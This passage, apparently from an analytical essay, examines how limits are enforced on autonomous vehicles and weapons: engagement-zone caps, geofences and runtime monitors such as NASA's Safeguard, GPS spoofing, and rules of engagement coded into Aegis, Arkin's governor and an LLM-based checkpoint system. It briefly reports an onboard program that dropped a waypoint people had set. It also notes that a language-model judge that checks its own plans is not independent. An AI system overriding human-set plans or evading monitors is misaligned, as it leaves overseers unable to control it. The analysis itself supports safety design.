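The cap on attacks has to cover all the aircraft on a mission together. Ten aircraft with a cap of two each could make 20 attacks, and if they run the same software, they may all make the same mistake. Without a reliable link between the aircraft, the commander would have to divide the shared cap among them before take-off, perhaps allowing some to search but not to attack. An enemy could also exploit a low cap with decoys, since two plywood launchers could use up a cap of two while the real launchers drove away.

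### A convoy enters an empty zone

The calculations so far assume that the commander knows roughly how much civilian traffic to expect. Suppose instead that a reconnaissance drone surveys the zone at two o'clock and finds no civilian vehicles. The commander approves the zone on that basis, and the armed aircraft begins its search at three. By then, a convoy of 12 aid lorries has driven in.

The aircraft could now attack the convoy without breaking its limits on area, time or number. Only the limit on target type protects the lorries, and the aircraft relies on image-recognition software to apply it. If the software has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each lorry for a launcher, the chance that it mistakes at least one is about 11%. But lorries in a convoy are often the same model, so if the software mistakes one, it could well mistake others. In that case, the limit on number would stop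 the aircraft after two attacks.

The survey was correct at two o'clock but could not stay reliable for long, because a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h could reach the zone within an hour from up to 30 km away. To be sure at two that no such vehicle would be inside at three, the staff would have needed to survey about 5,600 square kilometres, 14 times the area of the zone.

A kill box would not have kept the convoy out. Friendly units learn about kill boxes from the airspace control order, but the drivers of an aid convoy never see it. Even if the aid agency had told the military about its route, the news might have arrived too late. Fillman and DeFore say that staff may have updated the order up to 12 times a day at the start of past large operations. Even at that rate, updates would be two hours apart on average, which is three times the length of the aircraft's mission. There are procedures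 for urgent changes, but an aircraft without a radio link could not receive those changes.

One remedy is to give the survey its own expiry time. If the aircraft had to hold fire unless a sensor had checked the zone in the past 15 minutes, a vehicle could have come from at most 7.5 km away. The staff would then need to survey about 1,200 square kilometres, still three times the area of the zone but much more practical.

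The commander could also have the aircraft check the assumption that the zone is empty. For example, the aircraft might have to stop attacking if it detected three or more vehicles travelling together. This test is more reliable than identifying each vehicle, because software can usually detect a vehicle more easily than it can tell a launcher from a lorry. However, real launchers may travel with support vehicles, and an enemy who learned of the rule could send lorries along with every launcher. The rule makes most sense near roads that civilians use. In open desert, a commander might reasonably decide that it would protect more launchers than civilians.

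### Six answers for engagement zones

The six questions to ask about any limit have these answers for an engagement zone.

| Question | Engagement zone |
|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | Using force, but not flying or searching |
| Which variables does it need? | The point of impact, the time, the type of target and the number of earlier attacks |
| Who or what judges them? | A navigation receiver, a clock and a counter, with image-recognition software or another sensor for the type of target |
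| What enforces it? | A component that can block weapon release or, in a single-use weapon, the guidance software |
| What is the fallback? | Stop or ask the operator; without a link, hold fire and fly home or, for a single-use weapon, self-destruct |
| When does the permission expire? | When the window closes, when the aircraft reaches its cap, or when the survey behind the zone is too old |

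## Geofences: limits on where a vehicle may go

A geofence applies to the vehicle, not to its weapons. A delivery drone, for instance, might have to stay within a valley but away from the hospital in the middle of it.

Civil aviation engineers have made more progress on enforcing geofences than anyone has on most other limits, because a vehicle's location is easier to check than a target's type. Their designs show how much is needed to reliably enforce even a limit that is easy to check.

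### How a geofence works

Before the trip, someone stores the boundary, usually as a list of corner points that form a closed polygon, with a maximum height and sometimes a minimum. An error in the stored boundary undermines every later step, as the kill box's missing data code did. Boundaries also go out of date. Fortune (2015) reported that the drone maker DJI was working with a data company to add temporary restrictions to its maps, such as those for stadiums during events.

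During the trip, the vehicle repeatedly estimates its position, normally from GPS or another satellite system. Good geofence software also needs the vehicle's speed and the possible error in the position estimate. The example in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) takes as input the position, the speed in three directions, and the receiver's horizontal and vertical accuracy.

The software then tests whether the position lies inside the polygon. One method, ray casting, draws a straight line from the vehicle to a point far away and counts how often the line crosses the boundary. If the count is odd, the vehicle is inside. In an L-shaped area, for example, the line might leave, re-enter and leave again, making three crossings. If the line passes exactly through a corner, a program that doesn't handle this case correctly may count one crossing as two and get the wrong answer.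 A second method, the winding number, follows a point once around the boundary and adds up the changes in its direction from the vehicle. The total is a full turn if the vehicle is inside and zero if it is outside.

A moving vehicle can be inside the boundary but already unable to stop before crossing it. The software therefore also has to predict the vehicle's path and act before the vehicle reaches the boundary.

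### How early the vehicle must act

For a vehicle that can brake, such as a drone with several rotors, the distance needed is

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the speed towards the line, t the delay before braking starts, a the braking rate and e the largest expected error in position. At 30 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s, a braking rate of 5 m/s² and a position error of 10 m, the vehicle travels 15 m before it starts to brake and 90 m while braking. With the position error added, it must act 115 m before the line.

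Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 15 m/s the buffer is 40 m, and at 60 m/s it is 400 m. In a square 1 km across, a 115 m buffer leaves 59% of the area free for normal flight, but a 400 m buffer leaves only 4%. A buffer that changes with speed therefore wastes much less space than one sized for the fastest case.

Delay adds most to the buffer when someone has to make a decision. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) allows 20 seconds for decision-making, which at 250 knots means a buffer of 2,572 m. If the drone in the example had to wait 20 seconds instead of half a second, its buffer would grow from 115 m to 700 m, and no point in the 1 km square would be far enough from the edge.

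A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away. The radius of a level turn is

R = V²/(g tan φ)

where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. An aircraft that flies straight at the line uses up one full radius before it is parallel to it. At 30 m/s and 45° of bank, that is 92 m, to which the designer must add the delay, the position error and the time to roll into the turn. A jet at 200 m/s banked at 60° needs about 2.4 km. Banking at 75° cuts this to 1.1 km, but the pilot then feels nearly four times normal gravity instead of twice.

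The jet also needs a space 4.7 km wide to reverse course at a 60° bank, so it cannot safely turn back in a narrower corridor. Planners have to check the width of the permitted area as well as the position of its edge.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software on a modified F-16 that replaces the fixed buffer with a continuous simulation of a 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state. The pilot has full control while the simulated turn stays well clear of the boundary. As the margin shrinks, the software blends more of the turn's commands into the pilot's, and at zero margin it would fly the turn alone.

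In September 2024, the aircraft completed all 14 test points, some of which covered limits on height and g-force. In one geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary, and the software turned the aircraft parallel to it. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, but the aircraft did not cross it.

The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. In the tests, the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model.

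### NASA's Safeguard

Many drones have a geofence built into the autopilot. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, point out that such a geofence relies on the same hardware and software as the rest of the flight. A fault that sends the drone off course could therefore disable the geofence too.

NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit, which Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *SAFEGUARD* as independent of the autopilot. It draws three nested boundaries. The drone must never cross the outermost one, the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it by the greatest distance the drone could travel after an emergency shutdown. The warning boundary is further in, at a multiple of that distance that the operator can adjust.

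A drone keeps moving after its motors are cut. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 8 m/s at a height of 30 m would travel another 20 m horizontally before it hit the ground. Safeguard therefore recalculates its boundaries as the drone's speed changes.

At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn back. If the autopilot doesn't, Safeguard sends a second signal to a separate mechanism that can cut the power or open a parachute. Safeguard runs both ray casting and the winding-number test. NASA checked the boundary software with formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, and found awkward shapes that the algorithms had to handle.

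In one set of flights, the team left Safeguard unconnected and flew a drone back and forth across a boundary. The unit raised no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another, a drone flew at 8 m/s towards a no-fly zone above a road junction. Safeguard's warning made it back away, and it approached twice more, getting closer each time because it was flying more slowly. When the team then simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to the warning, Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the zone.

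*Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations* (Moore, Balachandran and colleagues) reports 123 flights in 2017 and 2018, some of them with Safeguard, and again no false alarms or missed detections. On one flight, the team deliberately placed a waypoint outside the permitted area. After the drone had tried several times to reach it, a separate decision-making program on board dropped the waypoint and went on to the next. The geofence kept the drone inside the permitted area, but the program changed the route that people had set.

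These results are good, but they come from the system's own developers, who mostly flew small drones on a NASA site. At 8 m/s, the braking formula gives a buffer of only about 20 m, so a success at that speed is weak evidence that the system would work at 30 m/s. Wind was also an unsolved problem. Young and colleagues considered assuming the worst forecast wind, or grounding drones when the wind was too strong.

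### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

Safeguard is a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks behaviour during operation and steps in when the system is about to break a limit. The standards organisation ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) gives a general design for such monitors.

The standard starts from a "complex function" that engineers have not developed to normal aviation standards, such as an autopilot that uses machine learning. Four trusted components surround it:

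- an input manager, which checks the incoming data
- a safety monitor, which decides whether the aircraft is heading for trouble
- a recovery function, which carries out a simple manoeuvre such as levelling off or landing
- a switch, which gives control to either the complex function or the recovery function

The monitor uses a trigger threshold set inside the hard limits. When the vehicle crosses this threshold, the monitor hands control to the recovery function. Crossing the hard limits counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. Designers must account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery, as in the 115 m calculation for one drone. They should also avoid frequent false alarms and rapid switching in and out of recovery.

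This design, known as the Simplex architecture, greatly reduces what engineers need to prove. They can show that a small program recognises a boundary and that a landing routine works, even if they can never show that a learned autopilot always flies well. They can also update the autopilot without repeating all of that work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design as a complement to checks made before deployment, particularly where full verification isn't feasible.

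The ASTM standard assures protection only in conditions where the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can handle it. If landing is the only recovery, a drone over a lake has no protection, however good its monitor. The standard therefore requires designers to determine these conditions and keep the aircraft within them, which may require a geofence.

The untrusted component can be a person. ASTM's example is the system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground and gives it back once the aircraft is clear.

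### Limits that bind and limits that advise

DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used to build binding limits into its products. A drone compared its GPS position with a stored map and would not fly into a restricted zone. On 13 January 2025, the company changed this in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that former Restricted Zones would become Enhanced Warning Zones. Operators there now receive alerts instead of automatic restrictions (DroneDJ, *No more automatic No-Fly Zones*, 2025). DJI had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

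DJI argued that operators carry the final responsibility, and that rules and methods of identifying drones had improved since it introduced the system in 2013. This argument is reasonable, because a binding geofence also stops people who have permission. Fortune had given the example of an airline that might want to use drones for its own checks. But operators still need the FAA's approval to fly in those zones, so the change gave them no new legal authority and only removed an obstacle for those who fly there without approval, whether by mistake or on purpose.

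Laws can also set boundaries. The FAA has proposed letting those who run critical sites apply for flight restrictions, which sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) likens to a "virtual no trespassing sign". Such a restriction gives the authorities grounds to punish a drone's operator, but it does not physically stop the drone from entering.

The two kinds of limit differ in what happens when whoever is flying ignores them. The F-16 stayed outside the boundary while its pilot pushed towards it, and Safeguard landed a drone whose autopilot disregarded the warning. Under DJI's new system, the drone keeps flying. That may be acceptable when a trained person sees the alert, but on an autonomous vehicle with nobody watching, an alert has no effect unless some other component has to act on it.

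### Driverless taxis: place, road and weather

Driverless taxis have geofences too, but location is only one of their limits. Developers declare the conditions in which the car may drive itself, and the industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. They can include the type of road, speed, time of day and weather.

In 2022, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, to charge for rides without a safety driver. The permit covered selected streets in San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. It excluded rides in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow.

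The time limit is easy to apply, since the company can refuse a 30-minute ride at 5.45 a.m. Weather limits are harder, because the car can turn before it reaches a street boundary, but fog can arrive while it is waiting at a red light. The car is then outside its permitted conditions, and turning back may not help. It needs a fallback that works in fog, such as pulling over, and must start early enough to find a safe place to stop.

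"Heavy fog" also has no exact boundary. Engineers must replace it with a condition the car can measure, perhaps visibility below 200 m, and accept that the measurement will sometimes be wrong. Fog makes errors more likely because it impairs the cameras and laser scanners that the car might use to detect it.

### When the position is wrong

Everything so far depends on knowing where the vehicle is. The 115 m buffer allows for 10 m of error. If a receiver places the drone 300 m further from the line than it really is, the drone will brake as designed but stop 290 m beyond the line, while its own data show it 10 m inside. The geofence is therefore a limit on sensed values rather than on facts. An attacker can cause such an error by sending counterfeit satellite signals, which is called spoofing.

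Losing the signal is less deceptive because the vehicle can detect the loss. It can continue for a while on inertial sensors, which estimate movement from acceleration, but their errors build up quickly. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by 10 m after 20 seconds, 90 m after one minute and 9 km after ten minutes. By then, the invented aircraft could not determine which half of its 20 km search area it was in.

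One response is to stop relying on a poor satellite signal. Safeguard was one of several monitors in later NASA flights, described in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Another monitor counted satellites and estimated the error in position. Its warning level was eight satellites and 5 m of error. At its failure level, six satellites and 10 m, it called for an immediate landing. This guards against weak reception, but a skilled attacker could imitate plenty of satellites and keep the estimated error small.

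Consistency checks can catch some false signals. ASTM requires the input manager to compare independent measurements with known models of behaviour, so an apparent jump of 300 m in a second should raise an alarm. A slow deception is harder to spot because it can look like ordinary sensor error. A false position that drifts at 1 m/s takes five minutes to move 300 m, and the inertial sensor described above would develop a speed error of that size on its own within 20 seconds.

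A second source of position data gives stronger protection. Safeguard's designers tested Locata, a network of ground transmitters that works without GPS. Moore and colleagues also tried it around a large steel gantry, where the metal and nearby trees disrupted satellite signals. If two sources disagree, it may be unclear which is wrong, so a designer may want a third. Ground transmitters suit a city or a test range, but an aircraft over enemy territory would need something else, such as a system that matches camera images of the landscape to a map.

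The fallback needs as much thought as the detection. If a drone lands whenever it loses its signal, anyone with a jammer can bring it down. Landing may still be the safest choice for a small delivery drone. But an armed aircraft that landed in its search area could be captured, so its designers might prefer it to hold fire and leave at the first sign of a signal problem, while its inertial sensors are still accurate enough to guide it.

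### What a geofence leaves open

Even a perfectly enforced geofence does not limit what the vehicle does inside it. The aircraft hunting missile launchers could stay within its search area and still attack the aid convoy, follow one lorry for 40 minutes or use up the fuel it needs to get home. Existing monitors for autonomous cars have a similar gap, because they concentrate on matters such as collisions and staying on the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes also checking whether a command leaves the car able to complete its mission within its remaining budget.

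Another limit on position can close some of these gaps. A rule that the aircraft must always be able to get home works like a circular geofence that shrinks as the fuel runs down. With ten minutes of flight left at 30 m/s, and no reserve, the radius is 18 km. Most of the gaps, however, are unrelated to position. Drawing the boundary more tightly reduces the number of people and objects that the aircraft can reach, but if the permitted area shrinks to a narrow path, the aircraft must follow a fixed route, which fails against moving targets.

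The answers to the six questions are simple for place alone and less so once other conditions are added.

| Question | Geofence |
|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | Where the vehicle may travel, but not what it does there |
| Which variables does it need? | Position, speed and the stored boundary; for a driverless taxi, also the road, time and weather |
| Who or what judges them? | A satellite receiver, ideally with a second source of position, and software that compares the position with the boundary |
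| What enforces it? | The autopilot or, more reliably, an independent monitor; nothing on board if the system only warns |
| What is the fallback? | Stop, turn away or land; for a taxi, pull over |
| When does the permission expire? | Often never, unless someone sets an end time or withdraws an outdated map |

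## Rules of engagement written as software

A geofence could keep the missile-hunting aircraft inside its search area but could not stop it from attacking the aid convoy there. Commanders use rules of engagement to prevent such attacks. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) quotes a definition in which these rules cover force and other acts that an opponent might take as provocation.

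Rules of engagement combine the law of war with policy and the aims of a particular mission, so they can be stricter than the law. Most real sets are secret, but *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) presents ten invented rules for robots guarding a checkpoint, which show how varied such rules can be. One forbids the robots to chase anyone beyond the perimeter without authorisation, and another forbids lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent. A third requires them to try to calm a situation before using force, and a fourth requires them to watch and wait when they cannot tell what someone intends.

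Some rules of engagement make little sense for a machine. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, all rules of engagement include the right of self-defence, and more detailed instructions specify whether that right covers defending others. An engineer who copied this rule into an uncrewed aircraft's software might allow the aircraft to kill people to save itself.

People still have the legal duty to follow the rules of engagement when those rules are written as software. Directive 3000.09, as reproduced in Scharre (2023), places that duty on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon.

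### Which rules translate into code

Limits on place, time and type of weapon translate easily into software. A program can enforce "no bombs heavier than 250 kg inside the town" using only the bomb's weight, the point of impact and a map.

Other rules depend on judgements that sensors cannot make, such as whether a driver has hostile intent. A car that speeds towards a checkpoint may contain a bomber or a driver whose brakes have failed. An engineer could substitute something measurable, such as whether the car speeds up after a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 cars pass the checkpoint, that 10 contain attackers, and that 9 of those 10 and 1% of the other cars speed up after a warning. The software would flag about 109 cars, and about 100 of them would be harmless.

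Proportionality is even harder to write as software. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage changes with events. For example, destroying a launcher matters more if it is the enemy's last one or is about to fire.

Engineers face a milder version of this problem with software agents. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that sorts the rules a user gives a coding agent into four groups. Ordinary code checks the simple rules, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. Clear rules that nobody can check reliably remain as guidance. The system sets aside any rule that is still ambiguous.

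An armed force could sort its rules in much the same way, except that it could not safely ignore the ambiguous ones. Ignoring an ambiguous rule about file names does little harm, but ignoring one about civilians removes their protection. Wherever such a rule might apply, the software would have to withhold force or leave the decision to a person.

Two other features of the *TellOnce* system would work well for rules of engagement. Each check must keep the meaning, scope and exceptions of the original rule, even if a simpler rule would be easier to verify. The system also tests each check on cases that comply with the rule, cases that violate it and cases where it does not apply, and activates the check only if every result is right. Military lawyers could supply the cases and the correct answers.

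### Aegis and Patriot

The US Navy has used coded rules for decades. Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, lets a ship's crew enter "doctrine statements", each of which pairs conditions with a response. The conditions are mostly things that sensors can measure, such as an object's speed, height, range and heading, and whether it answers an electronic challenge as a friendly aircraft should. The response may be an alert to the crew or, in the most automatic setting, a missile launch that goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

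The officers who write an Aegis doctrine statement decide beforehand that an object flying low and fast towards the ship counts as hostile, so the system does not have to work out anyone's intentions. Deciding early makes sense because a missile that travels at 300 m/s and first appears 25 km away will arrive in about 83 seconds. Treating movement as a sign of hostile intent is also safer at sea than at a checkpoint, because few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile.

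A rule of engagement written as software still depends on correct classification. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from the Tornado. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile.

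If the Tornado had been an anti-radiation missile, firing in self-defence would have been correct. The rule set a limit on sensed values, and the sensed value was wrong. Better rules might still have saved the crew. A British board of inquiry found the criteria for classifying such missiles too broad, because they covered types from around the world when the battery needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the battery had waited. A rule can allow for classification errors by requiring a delay or a second source, although a ship with 83 seconds to act has little time for either.

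### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to make software apply much more of the law than Aegis does. In 2009, he and two colleagues demonstrated an "ethical governor", a component between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out.

The governor first converts sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then checks these statements against a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The robot can use lethal force only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", applies. This is unusually strict, since rules of engagement often permit force without requiring it.

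If the attack passes, the governor searches through weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm. It then checks a table to see whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of that importance. If the attack fails any test, the governor blocks it and shows the operator which rule was responsible. Rules from the law of war stay in a permanent store that nobody can change without a second person's permission, and the rules for a single mission go into a temporary one.

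The researchers tested the governor on a simulated aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, but the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

In the first result, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. It had no rule about funerals, and the landmark rule would not have protected the same mourners in an open field.

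The second result depended on numbers that people had supplied. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of such systems, concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate. Arkin's prototype avoided the problem because the researchers invented the blast radii and filled in the table of acceptable harm themselves, so the software was looking up a judgement that people had already made. A commander might accept that, but would then need to approve every entry in the table. Arkin's team also assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately and estimate how certain each identification was, tasks at which the Patriot system failed.

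### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission language

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School started from the orders that officers already give to crews. Their Autonomous Vehicle Command Language expresses a mission as a short series of goals that both an officer and a vehicle can read. In their standard example, an underwater vehicle searches one area, takes a sample, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and returns.

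Each goal is subject to constraints. Some apply to the whole mission, such as keeping all safety equipment working, and others to particular goals, such as staying at least 1,000 m from shipping lanes or at least 20 m deep. A goal can end in success, in failure or because the vehicle is about to break a constraint, and the officer specifies what comes next in each case. If the missile-hunting aircraft lost sight of a launcher, that would count as a failure, and the aircraft might go back to searching. Detecting civilians near the launcher would trigger a constraint, and the aircraft might then hold fire and ask a person.

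This layout lets an officer rehearse the mission on paper. With five goals, three possible endings for each and no loops, there are at most 243 routes through the plan. With 20 goals there could be about 3.5 billion, so larger missions need automatic checks. For these checks, Brutzman and colleagues translate missions into a formal model, which can show that the vehicles are capable of completing their goals and that no route through the plan breaks a constraint.

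The proof assumes that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a particular constraint. The model records this ability as a property called "canIdentify", which someone enters as a fact and the proof does not test. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot can interpret its situation well enough. The assumption is reasonable for constraints on depth or distance from a shipping lane. If the constraint were "do not endanger civilians", the mission could still kill civilians despite a correct proof, because the vehicle might not recognise that they were in danger.

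The team tested earlier versions of its mission software at sea on two small uncrewed submarines. Those trials did not include the ethical constraints, which the team added later.

### The targeting cycle as formulas

Arkin's governor used a table to decide how much civilian harm was too much, and a search to find the attack that would do the least. In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, proposed explicit formulas for both decisions. They went through the commander's targeting cycle and wrote out the legal test that belongs at each stage. Their proportionality test allows an attack only if

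IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the expected military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio.

The design has two parts. Machine learning, trained on scores that people have given to other outcomes, predicts what each possible attack would do and scores the results for harm and advantage. Explicit rules then apply the legal tests to those scores. Kwik and colleagues argue that the tests must be open to inspection, but the scoring can be less transparent because the law leaves these assessments to a commander's judgement.

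That division makes it easier to find out which test an attack passed, but the test can be no more accurate than the scores it uses. Suppose p is 0.5, and an attack has an advantage of 10 and a true expected harm of 6. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.6, so the software should reject the attack. If the learned part puts the harm at 4, the ratio falls to 0.4 and the attack passes, although an inspector would find the arithmetic correct.

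Even a simple legal rule is easy to get wrong in code. Under the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol, an attacker who can choose between targets with similar military advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The paper's formula selects target x if the two advantages are about equal and x would cause less harm, and otherwise selects target y. If x offers an advantage of 10 with a harm of 1, and y offers 5 with a harm of 3, the advantages are not similar and the rule does not apply. A lawyer would see this, but a computer following the formula literally would select y, which offers less advantage and would cause more harm.

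The formula for minimising harm selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, so it would select an attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10 over one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 2. Commanders may weigh lost advantage when they decide which precautions are feasible, but not all of them would accept four times the harm in this case, so the choice of formula is a question of policy.

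Kwik and colleagues did not build such a system and make no claim about whether it is feasible. They expect software to be able to distinguish military from civilian aircraft before it can distinguish fighters from civilians on the ground.

### A language model that looks up the rules

Language models offer a way to use rules of engagement without first turning them into logic. The system that Solanki and colleagues described in April 2026 keeps its 30 rules in ordinary English. Ten are rules of engagement, ten cover procedure and ten cover what each kind of robot can do.

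When a command arrives, the software compares its wording with every rule and retrieves the three closest matches. A language model receives the command, these three rules and the current state of the robots, and writes a plan. The same model, with different instructions, then judges whether the plan complies.

In a test at a simulated checkpoint with four gates, four small models each received the same ten commands. All four ran on an ordinary desktop processor. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded on all ten commands and took an average of 4.17 seconds from command to completion. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight according to the judge, and on seven under a stricter count that required it to follow every rule exactly. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst and failed every command about unknown vehicles.

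The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A system that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten commands about once in 18 attempts. Only one command explicitly tested a violation, by telling the robots to send everything to the east gate, which would break a procedural rule that each gate must have at least one robot. No command called for force, so the experiment did not test whether the system would refuse an unlawful attack.

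Retrieval creates another risk, because the model that writes the plan receives only three of the 30 rules. In the researchers' example, the command is "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate." The software retrieves an inspection procedure, a rule on checking identity and a rule on restricted zones. It leaves out the rule against lethal force without confirmed hostile intent, and the rule that limits robots to observing and reporting when civilians may be present. Both are left out because of their wording. The rule on civilians, for example, shares only the word "is" with the command.

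With only 30 short rules, the designers could give the model all of them every time. The four models in the test date from 2023 or 2024, and a stronger model would probably interpret the rules better. The judge is a more lasting problem, because a model that misreads a rule when it writes a plan may well misread it again when it checks the plan, so the check is far from independent.

### Two ways of handing decisions back

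Other designs leave fewer judgments to the software. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes machine-readable files that state what an AI system may do. An example for a military planning assistant forbids it to use force on its own and requires it to refer every choice of target to a person. These rules can be written fully in code because a person judges hostile intent and proportionality.

In November 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed a more elaborate arrangement in *Law at the Speed of AI*. A planner would write an operation order in the usual format and pair paragraphs with coded rules that permit or forbid particular acts. An officer's approval would seal the text and code together and record who had set the limits. In a fictional exercise, a rescue drone in the mountains carries four such rules on a dedicated chip, which blocks any manoeuvre outside them even when the radio link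 fails. For some kinds of attack, the system could require several named officers to approve, each from a separate system.

The proposal has not yet been tested empirically. It could help investigators establish who approved which version of a rule, and it might prevent a mismatch like the one between the kill box manual and the software. It would not make the drone better at recognising people. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and warn that poorly drafted clauses could do more harm than they prevent.

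### Schieman's argument

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, doubts that coding the rules one by one can work. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) responds to Arkin's case for building lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Arkin argued that soldiers often break the law of war, so robots need only obey it more often than soldiers do. Schieman replies that even soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires, and that this understanding is harder to build into a robot than it seems.

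He gives three reasons. First, rules range from exact instructions to broad principles, and some forbid while others permit or require. Second, their words have no fixed meaning. The duty to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians could be very strict or very lax, depending on how a community uses "reasonable". Third, nobody can apply one rule without considering others. A 1907 treaty forbids killing an enemy "treacherously". Over time, lawyers settled on reading this as a ban on assassination, which is not obvious from the wording.

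His hardest case involves ambulances. The law protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles, including some that seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. Deciding whether to fire on one requires knowing why the law protects medical vehicles, what the local rule says and how the enemy has been behaving.

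Schieman has some sympathy for the objection that a machine need not understand the law if it behaves lawfully, but thinks a system that learned from examples of lawful conduct would acquire only an approximation of the rules. It might learn that attacking civilians is usually wrong rather than always wrong, and nobody could be sure which rule it had learned. It might also fail in situations unlike those in its training.

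Some of this is out of date, because Schieman wrote when ChatGPT was new and language models have since become much better at interpreting rules and comparing them with earlier cases. The problem he raised of shifting meanings is now less severe for a machine that has a good description of the scene. But the aircraft still has to produce that description from its sensors, and even a perfect understanding of "treacherously" would not have helped a Patriot battery recognize that its target was a Tornado.

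### Code that only forbids

A more practical reply to Schieman is that the code need not capture the whole law if it only has to forbid actions. Nallur distinguishes rules, which typically define what a system may do in a given context, from constraints, which define what must never happen. Code can forbid more than the law does. If the aircraft may not attack when it detects anyone within 500 m of the target, it never has to weigh those people's lives against the value of a launcher. It will forgo some lawful attacks and can still fail to detect someone, but the commander can keep every other judgement.

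The checkpoint rule "do not enter restricted zones unless a verified threat is present" is a good test of both positions. The first half is a geofence, but the exception in the second half raises all of Schieman's problems. It permits a robot to enter but does not require it to. "Threat" might or might not cover a man with a rifle on his shoulder in a region where many farmers carry one. The rule also does not specify who verifies the threat, whether the threat must be inside the zone, or whether the robot must leave once the threat has gone.

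Other rules can conflict with this one. Suppose an armed man runs into a restricted fuel depot, civilians may be inside, and the nearest robot is the only one guarding the north gate. The rule on restricted zones might let the robot enter, but the rule on civilians would limit it to observing and reporting, and the rule on gates would keep it where it is. The meaning of the restricted-zone rule can even change inside the system. In a simplified example of the text that the language model receives, Solanki and colleagues shorten the prohibition to an instruction to protect access points to restricted zones.

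If the code contains only prohibitions, the exception is lost and the robot must stay out of every restricted zone, even while a real attacker sets fire to the depot inside. This is easy to enforce, but it is a different rule, and the commander should approve it as such.

A better version keeps the exception but has a person make the judgement. An officer who has verified a threat issues a permission for one zone, with an expiry time. The software checks only whether the robot holds a valid permission for that zone. If the radio link is down, the robot stays out of the zone.

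Schieman is therefore right about the exception, and the reply works for the prohibition. How useful the reply is depends on how much harm holding back would do. A robot at a checkpoint with guards nearby can usually wait for an officer, but a ship under missile attack cannot wait. Its officers must decide in advance which measurements count as a threat and accept that some of those measurements will be wrong.

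### Six answers for rules of engagement

| Question | Rules of engagement written as software |
|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | Using force and, in some sets, pursuit, warnings and entry to certain places |
| Which variables does it need? | Place, time and type of weapon; for the harder rules, the target's identity, hostile intent, expected civilian harm and military advantage |
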